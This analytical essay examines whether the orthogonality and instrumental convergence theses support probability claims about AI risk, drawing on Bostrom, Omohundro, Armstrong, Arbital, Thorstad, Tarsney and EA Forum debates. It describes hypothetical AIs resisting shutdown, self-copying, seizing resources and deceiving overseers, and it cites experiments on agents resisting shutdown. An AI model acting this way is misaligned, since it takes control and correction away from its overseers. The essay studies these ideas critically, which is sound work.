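# How orthogonality and instrumental convergence came to be cited as predictions about AI

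## What the two theses said when they were first stated

The orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis are claims about the goals of intelligent agents. Both come from early philosophical writing on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, and later authors quote the wording that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave them in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence can go with almost any goal, including goals that people would find pointless or appalling. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different goals would still share some aims, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, because these help achieve nearly any goal. Writers on AI risk use the two theses to explain how a highly capable system could do great harm without malice and without anyone intending it.

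Many of them have also cited the theses to support forecasts that the systems people build will probably have harmful goals, or will probably try to take power. Such a forecast needs a probability. Whether the theses supply one depends on their exact wording and on the arguments first given for them. The early texts are more careful than their reputation suggests in some places and less careful in others.

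A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with a final goal. One of Bostrom's examples is filling in a tax return, which few people have any urge to do but most do anyway, to avoid trouble that would get in the way of things they care about. A goal can be of both kinds. Most people value staying alive for its own sake and also because they have plans to finish. A machine might value its survival only because it has something to finish.

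### Orthogonality in Bostrom's paper

Bostrom begins by warning against attributing human motives to machines. He pictures a space of all possible minds, in which humans occupy one small cluster. Hannah Arendt, the political theorist, and Benny Hill, the television comedian, seem as different as two people can be, yet someone comparing their brains might be unable to tell whose was whose. An evolved alien would probably have some motives that we would recognise, to do with food, injury or offspring, but an artificial mind need not have any of them. Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on Boracay, calculate the digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible.

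Bostrom had used the paperclip example nine years earlier, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He thought it "perfectly possible" for a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, to have making paperclips as its only goal. One sentence earlier, he had found nothing implausible in a superintelligence that wanted only to serve humanity and had no wish to revolt. Both were examples of what could exist. He thought which one would exist was up to the designers, who would specify the machine's original motivations, and he presented the paperclip outcome as what could follow if a well-meaning team of programmers made a big mistake.

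In 2012 Bostrom turned the example into a general principle. Intelligence and final goals, he wrote, are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Each point on a graph of the two stands for a logically possible agent. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He admits a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

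The orthogonality thesis is a very broad claim about what kinds of agents could exist. By itself, it does not imply anything about how common those agents are or will be.

Bostrom argues briefly for the orthogonality thesis on the ground that the search for good plans can serve any goal. Someone who wants to end malaria and someone who wants a world full of paperclips need the same abilities to forecast, organise and solve problems. Most of his argument replies to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would come to understand what is good and then act on it. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, better beliefs about morality would not change an agent's goals. Bostrom argues that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. An agent whose moral beliefs do motivate it could have other standing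 desires strong enough to override them, or high intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it. A machine might also be built so differently from us that it has nothing we would call a belief or a desire, and still pursue whatever goal its construction gives it.

Bostrom also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain on every day except Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this man's preferences were irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, since the man could still be a superb planner, and planning ability is what matters for predicting what a powerful system would do.

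*Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, a 2012 post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, objects that Bostrom gives no formal defence of the orthogonality thesis, only answers to objections, and that his remark about minds without beliefs or desires does little more than restate it. This is fair as a description of the paper, but it does limited damage to the thesis, which claims only that something is possible. To refute it, an opponent has to show that no capable planner could have the goal in question. Defining rationality to exclude paperclip makers would not stop such a planner from making paperclips. The post also points out that Bostrom's case for danger rests on the convergence thesis and would survive if orthogonality turned out to be false.

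Bostrom limits his claim in a footnote. He writes that almost any combination of intelligence and final goal is logically possible, but that this "does not imply that it would be practically easy" to give a superintelligence either an arbitrary goal or one that respects human beings, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence.

He also thought that people could predict some of what a superintelligence would do even if the thesis is true, and he described three ways to do so. If the designers can give the system the goal they intend, anyone who knows who will build it and what they want from it can predict its goal before it exists. If engineers make the system by copying a human brain in fine detail, it may inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Even someone who knows almost nothing about a system's final goals may be able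 to infer some of its intermediate goals, because almost any agent would have reasons to pursue them.

Bostrom's paper gives two ways to predict which final goals a real system would have, from design competence and from inheritance. Both start from how the system came into being, and the orthogonality thesis contributes nothing to either. Yet in the same passage Bostrom says the thesis implies "the independence of intelligence and final goals". That phrase is stronger than his definition, and it can be taken to support the independence reading, on which intelligence tells you nothing about an agent's goals.

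### Instrumental convergence in Bostrom's paper

In the second thesis, instrumental convergence, Bostrom writes that there are several instrumental values whose attainment "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for "a wide range ...". He infers that "these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

Bostrom gives five examples of instrumental goals. An agent whose final goal concerns the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. It has a reason to keep its current final goals, because a future self with different goals would work toward those instead. It also has reasons to improve its reasoning and knowledge, to seek better technology, and to acquire resources, since almost any project requires matter and energy.

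Nearly all of these instrumental goals come with qualifications that later summaries tend to drop. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust its promises, or to free the storage taken up by a part of them that it never expects to use. An agent with good expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom's example from nature is the sea squirt, which swims as a larva until it finds a suitable rock, then fixes itself there and digests part of its brain. The hand-loom weavers who resisted mechanical looms may have had excellent instrumental reasons, since whether a technology is better depends on the agent and its setting. Agents that lack easy ways of gathering resources, or that arrive after rivals have taken everything, may not find expansion worthwhile.

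Bostrom argues that the case for convergence is strongest for a superintelligence without serious rivals. Once such an agent could build a self-reproducing space probe, a single launch would be enough to acquire a large share of the reachable universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the extra resources to build defences, or computers to work out better plans. He extends the point to a goal as modest as making 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could use extra resources to keep checking the count, with ever smaller gains in certainty and no natural place to stop. Bostrom states that this requires an agent that has nothing better to do and that maximises expected utility, meaning that it always takes the action with the highest average value by its own standards.

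He also says that people might be able to foresee the likely aims of a superintelligence but not the particular actions it would take to achieve them, since it could find plans that no human had thought of.

Bostrom states his conclusions as warnings. He writes that we "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence will necessarily share the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence, humility or scientific curiosity, or that a machine with the final goal of calculating pi would keep out of humanity's way. These warnings are much weaker than claims that a superintelligence will lack those values or that the machine will interfere with people.

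### Where likelihood enters

In his 2012 paper, Bostrom grants that people might, with deliberate effort, build a superintelligence that values human welfare. He adds that it is no less possible, and "probably technically easier", to build one that values only the digits of pi. Near the start of the paper he makes the same comparison without the "probably". This is the closest he comes to comparing the chances of different final goals, and it concerns only how hard it would be to build systems with them. To conclude from this that simple goals are more likely, we must also assume that builders will choose the easier goal or end up with it by accident. That assumption about engineering could be true, because a team that fails to instil a complicated goal might be left with a simple one, and Bostrom's 2003 paperclip scenario was an accident of that sort. But the 2012 paper doesn't estimate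 how often such accidents would happen.

The first half of the convergence thesis is about what would help agents achieve their goals, and the second half is about what agents are likely to do. The strength of the second claim varies through the paper. It is strongest in the abstract, where agents with any of a wide range of final goals "will pursue similar intermediary goals". In the text that introduces the thesis, almost any intelligent agent is likely to pursue them. In the thesis itself, it is "many" agents. In the discussion of survival, Bostrom writes that agents will care about it only "to some degree", under a fairly wide range of conditions. In the conclusion, the pi-calculating machine has a reason "in many situations" to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats.

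In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) split the instrumental convergence thesis into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that some means would help achieve many goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that many agents would in fact pursue those means. Thorstad argues that it is hard to get from the first claim to the second because agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

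Arguments for catastrophe need an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue those means far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad calls this Catastrophic Goal Pursuit or, more plainly, the catastrophic pursuit claim. By analogy, many people want a salary, fewer would rob a bank for money, and hardly any want to rule the world. Thorstad found several recent papers on AI risk that define instrumental convergence only as the claim that those means are useful, and then assume or argue that agents will pursue them.

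A likelihood claim, unlike all of these, is about how probable it is that the systems people build will have certain goals or behave in certain ways. "Many intelligent agents" in Bostrom's thesis could mean many of the agents that could exist or many of those that will exist. His sentence is already a forecast only if it has the second meaning.

Bostrom argues that intelligent agents are likely to pursue useful means because a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental reasons that apply to it, and so to act on them. The argument works well for the agents in his examples. A machine whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi has no other goal that could outweigh an instrumental reason, so if it recognised that seizing the world's computers would yield more digits, it would seize them. Thorstad's bank customer also recognises an instrumental reason, but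 has other final goals that outweigh it. The paperclip maker and the sand counter show that strange goals are possible, and because each has only one goal, these examples also leave out the competing goals that most often keep an agent from using a useful means.

### Omohundro's drives

Bostrom credits the idea of convergence to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had described it earlier in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). Omohundro expected sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" to have a set of "drives", which he defined as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

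In a March 2008 talk on "The Basic AI Drives", published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Steve Omohundro used a chess-playing robot as his example because it sounds harmless. An unplugged robot can't play chess, so he argued that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being unplugged. He said it will also try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources, and he compared it to a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

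Omohundro argued that a system able to change its own program has a strong reason to do so, since it would keep benefiting from a faster algorithm. Because a careless change could alter its goals, the system will study itself closely and make those goals explicit. He argued that they would take the form of a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number for how desirable it is. He drew on an economic theorem that an agent is open to exploitation if it does not behave as if it were maximising the expected value of some such function. For example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel. Markets and evolution create pressure to fix only the weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting, but a machine that inspects its own design can look for all of them and remove them in advance.

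Once the machine has a utility function, it will protect that function from change, with three unusual exceptions. One is an agent that benefits from visibly committing itself to costly revenge to deter attackers. The machine will also protect itself, because its destruction scores very low on that function. It will acquire space, time, matter and energy, because having more of them helps with "almost all goals", and it has no particular reason to care whom it hurts in getting them.

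Bostrom kept most of Omohundro's conclusions but weakened the claim that agents will make their preferences consistent. He saw no strong general reason for them to do so, because removing every inconsistency takes effort and inconsistent preferences do little harm to an agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit them. He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge that willpower might resist, and people file taxes without any such urge.

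Omohundro's version is the more confident forecast of the two, but it is conditional, since he expected the drives to be present "unless explicitly counteracted." The chance that a real system will have them is therefore the chance that its makers do nothing about them, or try and fail. Omohundro argued that attempts to prevent self-improvement would fail. A system blocked from its own code will treat the barrier as a problem to solve, and one given a revulsion to changing itself may build other agents to make the changes. He thought it hopeless to keep such systems from improving themselves, and hoped instead to build human values into them from the start. His argument is that one kind of counteraction would not work on a very capable system with a goal that conflicts with it, which is not evidence about how many such systems people will build.

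### Later versions of orthogonality

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom's colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, set out to supply the arguments for orthogonality that Bostrom had mostly left out. He concedes that the thesis "taken literally, is false". Counterexamples include an agent that wants above all to be less efficient and one whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He therefore defends the narrower claim that high-intelligence agents "can exist having more or less any final goals", provided the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

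Armstrong argues for the thesis by describing ways to build an AI with any given goal. The theoretical agent AIXI, designed to earn as much reward as possible, works equally well whatever the reward is for. No computer could run AIXI, but Armstrong argues that it would be odd if a being with such powers always failed when it tried to design a realistic machine for some goal. For AI systems at the human level, he points to the range of human motives, from saints to serial killers, and argues that if people can build such systems at all, they could build one with any goal that some human being has ever had. He extends that range with a design in which one part of an AI works to avoid punishment and another hands out punishment according to any measurable goal, as a gunman can make a hostage do almost anything without changing how clever the hostage is.

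For the case of superintelligence, he considers an oracle, a system that only answers questions accurately. If a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips were connected to an oracle and could ask it which action would yield the most, the combined system would be a superintelligent paperclip maker. Anyone who denies orthogonality has to explain why nobody could ever build the oracle or connect it to such an AI.

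Armstrong thinks these arguments make the thesis more likely to be true of agents that people could build, but do not prove it. This does not mean that any particular goal is likely. He settles on a weaker version for these agents, that high intelligence "provides extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have".

Armstrong's word "constraint" can be read in two ways. It may mean that intelligence excludes few goals, which is still a claim about what is possible. Or it may mean that learning of an agent's intelligence should hardly change one's estimate of its goals, which is the independence reading. The first does not imply the second. A rich person could afford a house on nearly any street in a city, for example, but knowing that someone is rich may still be good evidence about where they live. None of Armstrong's constructions supports the independence reading, because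 building one paperclip maker in a thought experiment reveals nothing about how often intelligent systems turn out that way. His use of "could" favours the first reading. His opening survey of scientists, which contrasts the humane Darwin with the vindictive Newton, favours the second, since it is about how often intelligence and decency go together in real people.

He writes that the first advanced AI systems will come from a specific team with specific methods and aims, and that training will probably aim for a narrow range of goals. So for designers the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence does not guarantee good goals and that they will have to instil those goals with care.

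Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, distinguished a weak and a strong form of the thesis in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a page of the online reference work Arbital. The weak form is that for any achievable goal, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or specially complicated. Yudkowsky asks the reader to suppose that rich aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip. People could easily work out how to make a great many. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same questions about which plan yields how many, and no harder ones, so wanting them should not make it any less capable.

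The strong form is a claim about difficulty, not probability. If it is true, it removes one reason for thinking paperclip makers unlikely, which is that a mind with so pointless a goal would have to be defective. It does not affect the other reasons, including that nobody wants to build such a thing. Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that orthogonality has no bearing on whether a researcher would want to build a paperclip maker or a nice AI. He concludes from it that people can build a nice AI, and that they can also try and fail, in which case the machine will not become nice on its own.

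Readers of the page could vote on how probable they thought the thesis was. In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that 99% was "clearly crazy" if the paperclip agent had to match the efficiency of every rival. Yudkowsky proposed a looser test, which required the agent to be only about 95% as efficient in its thinking. Christiano replied that 99% was much too high even with the bar at 50%, though at that point he would call the thesis at least very likely. He also thought that if some goals did turn out to be incompatible with great capability, human values were more likely to be ruled out than the goal of making paperclips, which would be bad news. These percentages, like Armstrong's "likelihood", measure confidence in a claim about what is possible, so someone could be 99% sure that a paperclip maximiser is possible and also sure that nobody will ever build one.

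### From possible goals to probable ones

The companion page, Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, states plainly that claims about instrumental convergence "are not futurological predictions". They concern the whole range of possible agents. How likely real developers are to want to build agents without the convergent aims, and to succeed, is a separate question. The page also counts a means as convergent only if it belongs to the best available plan for most goals; being better than doing nothing is not enough. For example, a $20,000 plane ticket would help you get to San Francisco, but you would not buy it if someone else sold one for $400.

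Saying that a means serves "most goals" requires a way to count them, because there are endlessly many possible goals. The Arbital page gives a rough method, which is to take all computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long, keep those that could serve as workable utility functions, and call a means convergent if the best plans for at least 90% of them seem to include it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a probability distribution over the goals an agent might have, and asks what an instrumentally rational agent would do if its utility function were random. The distribution has to treat outcomes alike, so that swapping the values of two outcomes never changes a utility function's probability, and it may not rule out any utility function in advance.

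Tarsney uses these conditions to represent ignorance about the agent's final goals, and they are sensible for that purpose. But someone who knows how a system was made is no longer ignorant in that way. Training and design are meant to make some goals more likely than others, which these conditions rule out. So a result about most goals in Tarsney's sense supports a claim about what is likely in real systems only if training and design leave the probabilities of different goals roughly unchanged, or if there is a separate argument about which goals they produce.

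Tarsney says explicitly that more premises are necessary. He takes orthogonality to mean that training a very capable system "doesn't guarantee" any particular final goals. He adds a premise that it is hard to instil the right values, or at least hard to be confident before deployment that one has done so. From these he concludes only that nobody should be extremely confident, before deployment, that a default tendency is gone. A conclusion about catastrophe also requires the premise that a superhuman agent that values power would be a catastrophic danger. He does not know how much weight the whole argument deserves, partly because he does not know whether alignment will be hard.

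Suppose there are 1,000 possible final goals and 10 are safe, meaning that an agent pursuing any of them would not harm people along the way. Suppose also that orthogonality holds without exception, so a highly intelligent agent could have any of the 1,000. These assumptions don't determine the chance that the agent's goal is safe, which depends on how likely each goal is. If every goal is equally likely, the chance is 1%.

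Now suppose that training weights each safe goal 1,000 times as heavily as each unsafe one. The 10 safe goals then have a combined weight of 10,000 and the 990 unsafe ones a combined weight of 990, so the chance of a safe goal is 10,000 ÷ 10,990, or about 91%. Orthogonality is still true, because all 990 unsafe goals are still possible. The factor of 1,000 is invented, and training might favour the wrong goals. If it made each unsafe goal ten times as likely as each safe one, the chance of a safe goal would fall to about 0.1%, and orthogonality would still be true.

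The same example shows the difference between the usefulness claim and the catastrophic pursuit claim. Suppose that extra resources would help with 950 of the 1,000 goals, including all 10 safe ones, much as a bigger budget helps a hospital. If the goal is drawn uniformly, there is a 95% chance that the agent has a use for extra resources. The training that favours safe goals raises that chance to 10,940 ÷ 10,990, or 99.5%, but lowers the chance that the agent has an unsafe goal from 99% to 9%.

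## Orthogonality read as independence

People who cite the orthogonality thesis often drop Bostrom's "in principle" and say that intelligence and goals are independent. Someone who accepts this reading and also believes that most goals would be bad for us can easily conclude that a superintelligence will almost certainly be dangerous.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a 2022 post on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, criticizes this reading. Its author, known on the forum as Sasha, had been telling people that he doubted the level of risk from AI, and several of them responded with Bostrom's picture of intelligence and goals as two orthogonal axes. They used the picture as an argument that AI would be misaligned, whereas Bostrom's paper uses it to illustrate a conclusion.

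### Three claims under one name

Sasha separates three claims that people call the orthogonality thesis. The weakest is that almost any motivation could in theory go with high intelligence, so AI will not necessarily be friendly to humans. A stronger one is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, and people should be cautious until they are very confident otherwise. The strongest is that intelligence and motivation have almost nothing to do with each other, so alignment (getting an AI to have goals that suit people) is extremely unlikely.

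He accuses advocates of work on AI risk of switching between these claims in a motte-and-bailey argument, where someone defends the modest claim when challenged and returns to the bold one afterward.

In probability, intelligence and goals are independent if knowing how intelligent an agent is does not change the chance that it has any particular goal. Formally, P(*g* given *i*) = P(*g*) for every level of intelligence *i* and every goal *g*. The possibility claim requires only that, for almost every pair of *i* and *g*, an agent with that intelligence and that goal could exist.

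In a hypothetical population of 100 ordinary agents and 100 brilliant ones, 50 of the ordinary agents and 99 of the brilliant ones are friendly. The one unfriendly brilliant agent shows that an agent can be both brilliant and unfriendly. But intelligence is strong evidence of friendliness in this population, so the two are not independent.

Now suppose that 90 agents in each group are friendly. Independence holds exactly, since the chance is 90% whatever you know about an agent's intelligence, yet a brilliant agent is very probably friendly. So even the independence reading does not imply that AI is likely to be dangerous. The probability in Sasha's strongest claim comes from another premise, which he spells out. He says that a superintelligence's goal is in effect a random draw from an enormous space, and that only a tiny sliver of that space is compatible with human existence.

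### Why the word suggests "uncorrelated"

In geometry, orthogonal lines meet at a right angle, but statisticians also apply the word to variables. Sasha looked at two threads on a statistics question-and-answer site and found that by far the most popular contributions took it to mean "not correlated". He treats this as equivalent to independence, which is not quite right. If X is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and Y is X squared, their correlation is zero even though X determines Y. Still, a reader who thinks orthogonality means that intelligence does not predict goals is using an ordinary technical sense of the word.

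Correlation also requires quantities that can be ordered, and goals have no natural order. Sasha asks what the vertical axis of Bostrom's graph would represent. Calculating pi, for example, belongs neither above nor below making paperclips. The axis would have a meaning only if someone ranked goals by a standard, such as how friendly they are to humans. Whether more intelligent agents tend to have higher-ranked goals would then be a factual question, which drawing the axes at a right angle could not answer.

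The early texts did little to prevent the misreading. Armstrong begins his abstract by describing Bostrom's thesis as the idea that goals and intelligence "are independent of each other", then argues for a narrower version about which agents can exist. According to Arbital, orthogonality is meant to be "empirically-true-in-practice". The phrase is a warning against making the thesis true by definition, but a hurried reader could take "in practice" to refer to the systems people will build.

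Sasha also objects to Armstrong's choice of which view to argue against. Armstrong argues against the view that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals, and he lists claims that anyone who denies orthogonality must accept. These include that an oracle is impossible to build and that a superintelligence is certain to be able to trick any overseer. Sasha points out that someone could reject every claim on the list and still expect intelligent machines to have broadly similar motives, as human beings do. Refuting the view that all superintelligences would have one of these goals leaves open how common exceptions would be.

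### The two polls

Sasha posted a poll to find out how many people held the independence reading. It asked what the thesis implies about the relationship between intelligence and final goals, and 14 of 16 respondents answered that there is no relationship or only an extremely weak one. Someone then pointed out that they might have understood "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication", which is the possibility claim, so Sasha posted a second poll with different wording. In that poll, 10 of 13 people picked options describing theoretical possibility. But someone had commented early on that the option of no statistical relationship was "clearly false", and Sasha presumes that this put others off choosing it.

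He acknowledges that the sample was very small. His best guess is that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who know the thesis hold the independence reading, which implies little more than that the reading is not rare. The polls had about a dozen answers each and opposite results, so they cannot show which reading is more common, but they do suggest that people's answers depend heavily on the options offered.

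In the comments on *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that neither poll mentioned the people who would be building the AI. He accepts something like the claim that intelligence and goals are statistically unrelated across all possible intelligent algorithms. Though he is pessimistic about the outcome, he thinks it much less likely that an AI made by human programmers would have a goal drawn uniformly at random, since he hopes programmers do not choose algorithms at random.

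Sasha replied that he could not make sense of a statistical relationship in a space of possible algorithms unless actual instances populated it. Byrnes suggested taking all 2^8,000,000 one-megabyte programs, keeping those that pass some test of intelligence, and describing what remains. Counting each program once gives the word "independent" a definite meaning. But nobody has examined that set, so the claim that intelligence and goals are unrelated within it is a guess. Even if the guess is right, it describes a set of programs that laboratories don't sample from.

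### The citations

Sasha later added three prominent examples of the independence reading to his post. One is *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022), which compares spending on AI safety with spending on foods such as mushrooms, which need little sunlight and could feed people after a nuclear war. Two of its four authors had also published on AI safety. The introduction describes the goals of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do every human task at least as well as people, as "essentially arbitrary", citing Bostrom's 2012 paper. Because the machine could pursue those goals with great power, the paper infers "a potentially serious risk".

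"Arbitrary" could mean that the goals might be anything or that no goal is more likely than another, and Bostrom claimed only the first. The loose wording does little harm here, because a potential risk requires only that the first be true. The authors estimated the size of the risk separately, using a model based on one from the Oxford Prioritisation Project, and concluded that the food research was probably the better investment.

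Sasha quotes a plain claim about likelihood from the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). MacAskill describes the scenario most closely associated with Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence*, in which a single AI designs better and better versions of itself, and writes that its aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. The quoted lines do not mention orthogonality. The claim is also weaker than it looks, because an AI's aims could differ from humanity's in some respect without threatening anybody.

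The remaining example is a comment by Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety. Without a specific reason to think that we will be sampling from a tiny part of an enormous space, Miles asks, "why should we believe we will hit the target?" He assumes random sampling as the default and leaves it to the other side to give a reason for departing from it. One obvious reason is that developers are trying to hit the target. They may do so badly, but that would be a fact about them and their methods, and orthogonality gives no information about either.

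One of Sasha's readers cited another case, an exchange between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan. Yudkowsky began with orthogonality, which he summarized as "AIs are not automatically nice", added instrumental convergence and the possibility of rapid gains in capability, and concluded that unfriendly AI is a critical problem because an AGI "by default does things we regard as harmful". The reader objected that the argument shows only that AI will not necessarily be aligned. Borrowing a comparison from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, the reader said that people could in principle give a car any goal, but that this tells us almost nothing about what cars will do. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky promised "further reasons" why the problem might be hard in his next sentence. Caplan granted a non-trivial chance of dangerous AI, but only because he expected governments to build it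 on purpose.

Citations from the last two years are just as mixed. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reviews experiments in which AI agents resisted shutdown and restates Bostrom's thesis in terms of independence. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, also restates it in those terms but thinks it does not apply to large language models. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 blog post by the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book of that title, mentions orthogonality as a support for their case and announces a debate with Soares about it.

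Introductory pages differ in the same way. *What is the orthogonality thesis?*, on AISafety.info, defines the thesis only as a claim about what is possible. The EA Forum's topic page, edited by Pablo and Leo (2021), and the Orange Pill Wiki both include independence as well as possibility. *ai doom*, a post on the blog The Deep Dish by a writer whose estimate of the danger has fallen sharply, gives a definition that matches neither.

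| Source | Wording | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| *What is the orthogonality thesis?* (undated) | Any level of intelligence "is compatible with" any final goals | Possibility |
| Tarsney (2025) | Training a very capable system "doesn't guarantee" particular final goals | Possibility, applied to training |
| Armstrong (2013) | Goals and intelligence are "independent of each other" | Independence when summarising Bostrom, possibility in his own argument |
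| Pablo and Leo (2021–22) | "Not mutually interdependent", then "could in principle combine" | Independence, then possibility |
| Orange Pill Wiki (undated) | "Independent variables", then "compatible with any final goal" | Independence, then possibility |
| Chin (2026) | "Largely independent" | Independence |
| Heylighen (2026) | The "supposed independence" of knowledge and values | Independence, as a claim to reject |
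| Denkenberger and colleagues (2022) | "Essentially arbitrary" | Possibility or independence, in support of a potential risk |
| The Deep Dish (undated) | "No ironclad way to align" an AGI's goals | How hard alignment is to guarantee |
| Aaronson (2025) | One of the "crucial underpinnings" of the case for doom | No version stated; a premise for a likelihood claim |

Five of the ten passages use the language of independence, and three of those five also state or defend a possibility claim. Chin does neither, but he needs only the possibility claim to argue next that a capable system with a mundane objective "can still converge" on useful subgoals such as staying in operation. So "independent" often seems to be a careless synonym for "compatible". The wording matters more when a writer infers a probability from it or, like Heylighen, takes independence as the claim to refute.

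This hand-picked sample shows that the usage has lasted from Armstrong's paper to 2026, but not how common it is. Nobody seems to have systematically counted how authors cite the thesis. Sasha's polls come closest, but Sasha asked readers what the thesis means rather than how writers had used it.

### Was it ever more than a possibility claim?

Defenders of the thesis reply that it was always about which agents are possible, not which are likely. They add that the independence reading is too extreme for anyone to hold on reflection. If goals had no connection with what an agent understands, a superintelligence would be as likely as a human being to have goals concerning souls or phlogiston, the substance that early chemists believed burning things gave off. On this view, orthogonality can be true even if intelligence pushes agents strongly towards certain kinds of goals, as long as exceptions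 are possible.

This is right about Bostrom's definition, but "always" is too strong, given his phrase "independence of intelligence and final goals" and the opening of Armstrong's abstract. The AISafety.info page *What is the orthogonality thesis?* is unusually explicit that the thesis makes no prediction about which systems people will try to build, and so none about which will exist. A footnote describes the misreading that a real design process is "equally likely" to produce any set of goals.

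On this view, the thesis is meant only to rebut the idea that a sufficiently smart AI would automatically be good. Armstrong described his purpose in those terms when he posted a draft of his paper online. He was writing mainly for philosophers, not AI programmers, and would count the paper a success if it forced people who expect a clever AI to work out the right morality to give positive arguments for that expectation.

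Whether this is useful depends on what the opponent believes. One of Sasha's readers thought it almost trivial, because no sane person holds that a misaligned AGI is logically impossible. Another answered that many clever people assume, before looking into it, that a very intelligent machine would be benevolent. Both could be right. The possibility of a single intelligent paperclip maker refutes the view that intelligence *guarantees* goodness, but not the view that a highly intelligent AI will *probably* be good, which allows for exceptions. Persuading someone who holds the second view takes either evidence about real systems or the independence reading, and this may be part of the reason that stronger reading keeps coming back.

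Byrnes thought "orthogonality, therefore alignment is hard" was a wrong argument, but one that experts seldom make. He listed well-known writers on AI risk, among them Bostrom, Stuart Russell and Brian Christian, who rely on other considerations as well or instead, such as the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once a system optimises for it. Sasha answered that he had made no claim about experts. He was concerned about the non-experts who make up most of the effective altruism community, and who decide where to donate and which careers to recommend. One such reader wrote that until then they had thought the orthogonality thesis was the main reason researchers were worried. Another had never thought about the difference between the readings, but said the word had made them think of near-zero correlation because it reminded them of orthogonal vectors.

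Some defenders also stand by the word "orthogonality". They say it describes the space of possible minds before we know anything about how minds are made. A chart of people's heights and weights has axes at right angles, but the points fall roughly along a slanting line. On this account, intelligence and goals start out unrelated, and facts about architecture and training introduce any correlations.

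However, the comparison with a chart undercuts the defence, because any two quantities can be plotted on perpendicular axes, even related ones such as height and weight. If "orthogonal" refers only to the axes, it adds nothing to the claim that all the combinations are possible. If it means that intelligence and goals are unrelated until we learn how minds are made, it is a claim about a probability distribution over minds, and anyone who makes it has to specify that distribution and justify the choice.

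A commenter on Arbital posed a similar dilemma about the space of goals. If that space contains every goal that our current understanding of intelligence does not rule out, the thesis is probably false, because powerful minds that grasp ideas such as symmetry may face restrictions we don't yet know about. If it contains only the goals that powerful minds can have, the thesis is a tautology. The charge of tautology goes too far, since the claim that very few goals are ruled out would be substantive. But to test that claim, someone would have to describe the space without relying on knowledge of which goals powerful minds can have.

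### Aaronson and the practical version

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written in 2023 during a year at OpenAI working on safety, Aaronson rejected orthogonality "in its practically-relevant version". He was willing to believe, at most, in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". The joke depends on the statistical sense of "orthogonal", which is uncorrelated. The correlation between two sets of measurements is the cosine of the angle between them when each set, with its average subtracted, is treated as an arrow. An angle of 90 degrees gives a correlation of zero, 80 degrees gives about 0.17, and 60 degrees gives 0.5. Aaronson thus holds that intelligence is a guide to goals, though a weak one.

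Scott Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence that cared only about paperclips could exist, just as there are people with IQs of 180 who have mastered philosophy and science and now care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that far. The paperclip maker would have to understand human moral philosophy better than any human in order to deceive us, yet never use that understanding to question its own goal. Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis says that such an agent needs no special complications. Both are claims about how easily such a mind could come about, which is closer to a question of likelihood than whether one could exist at all.

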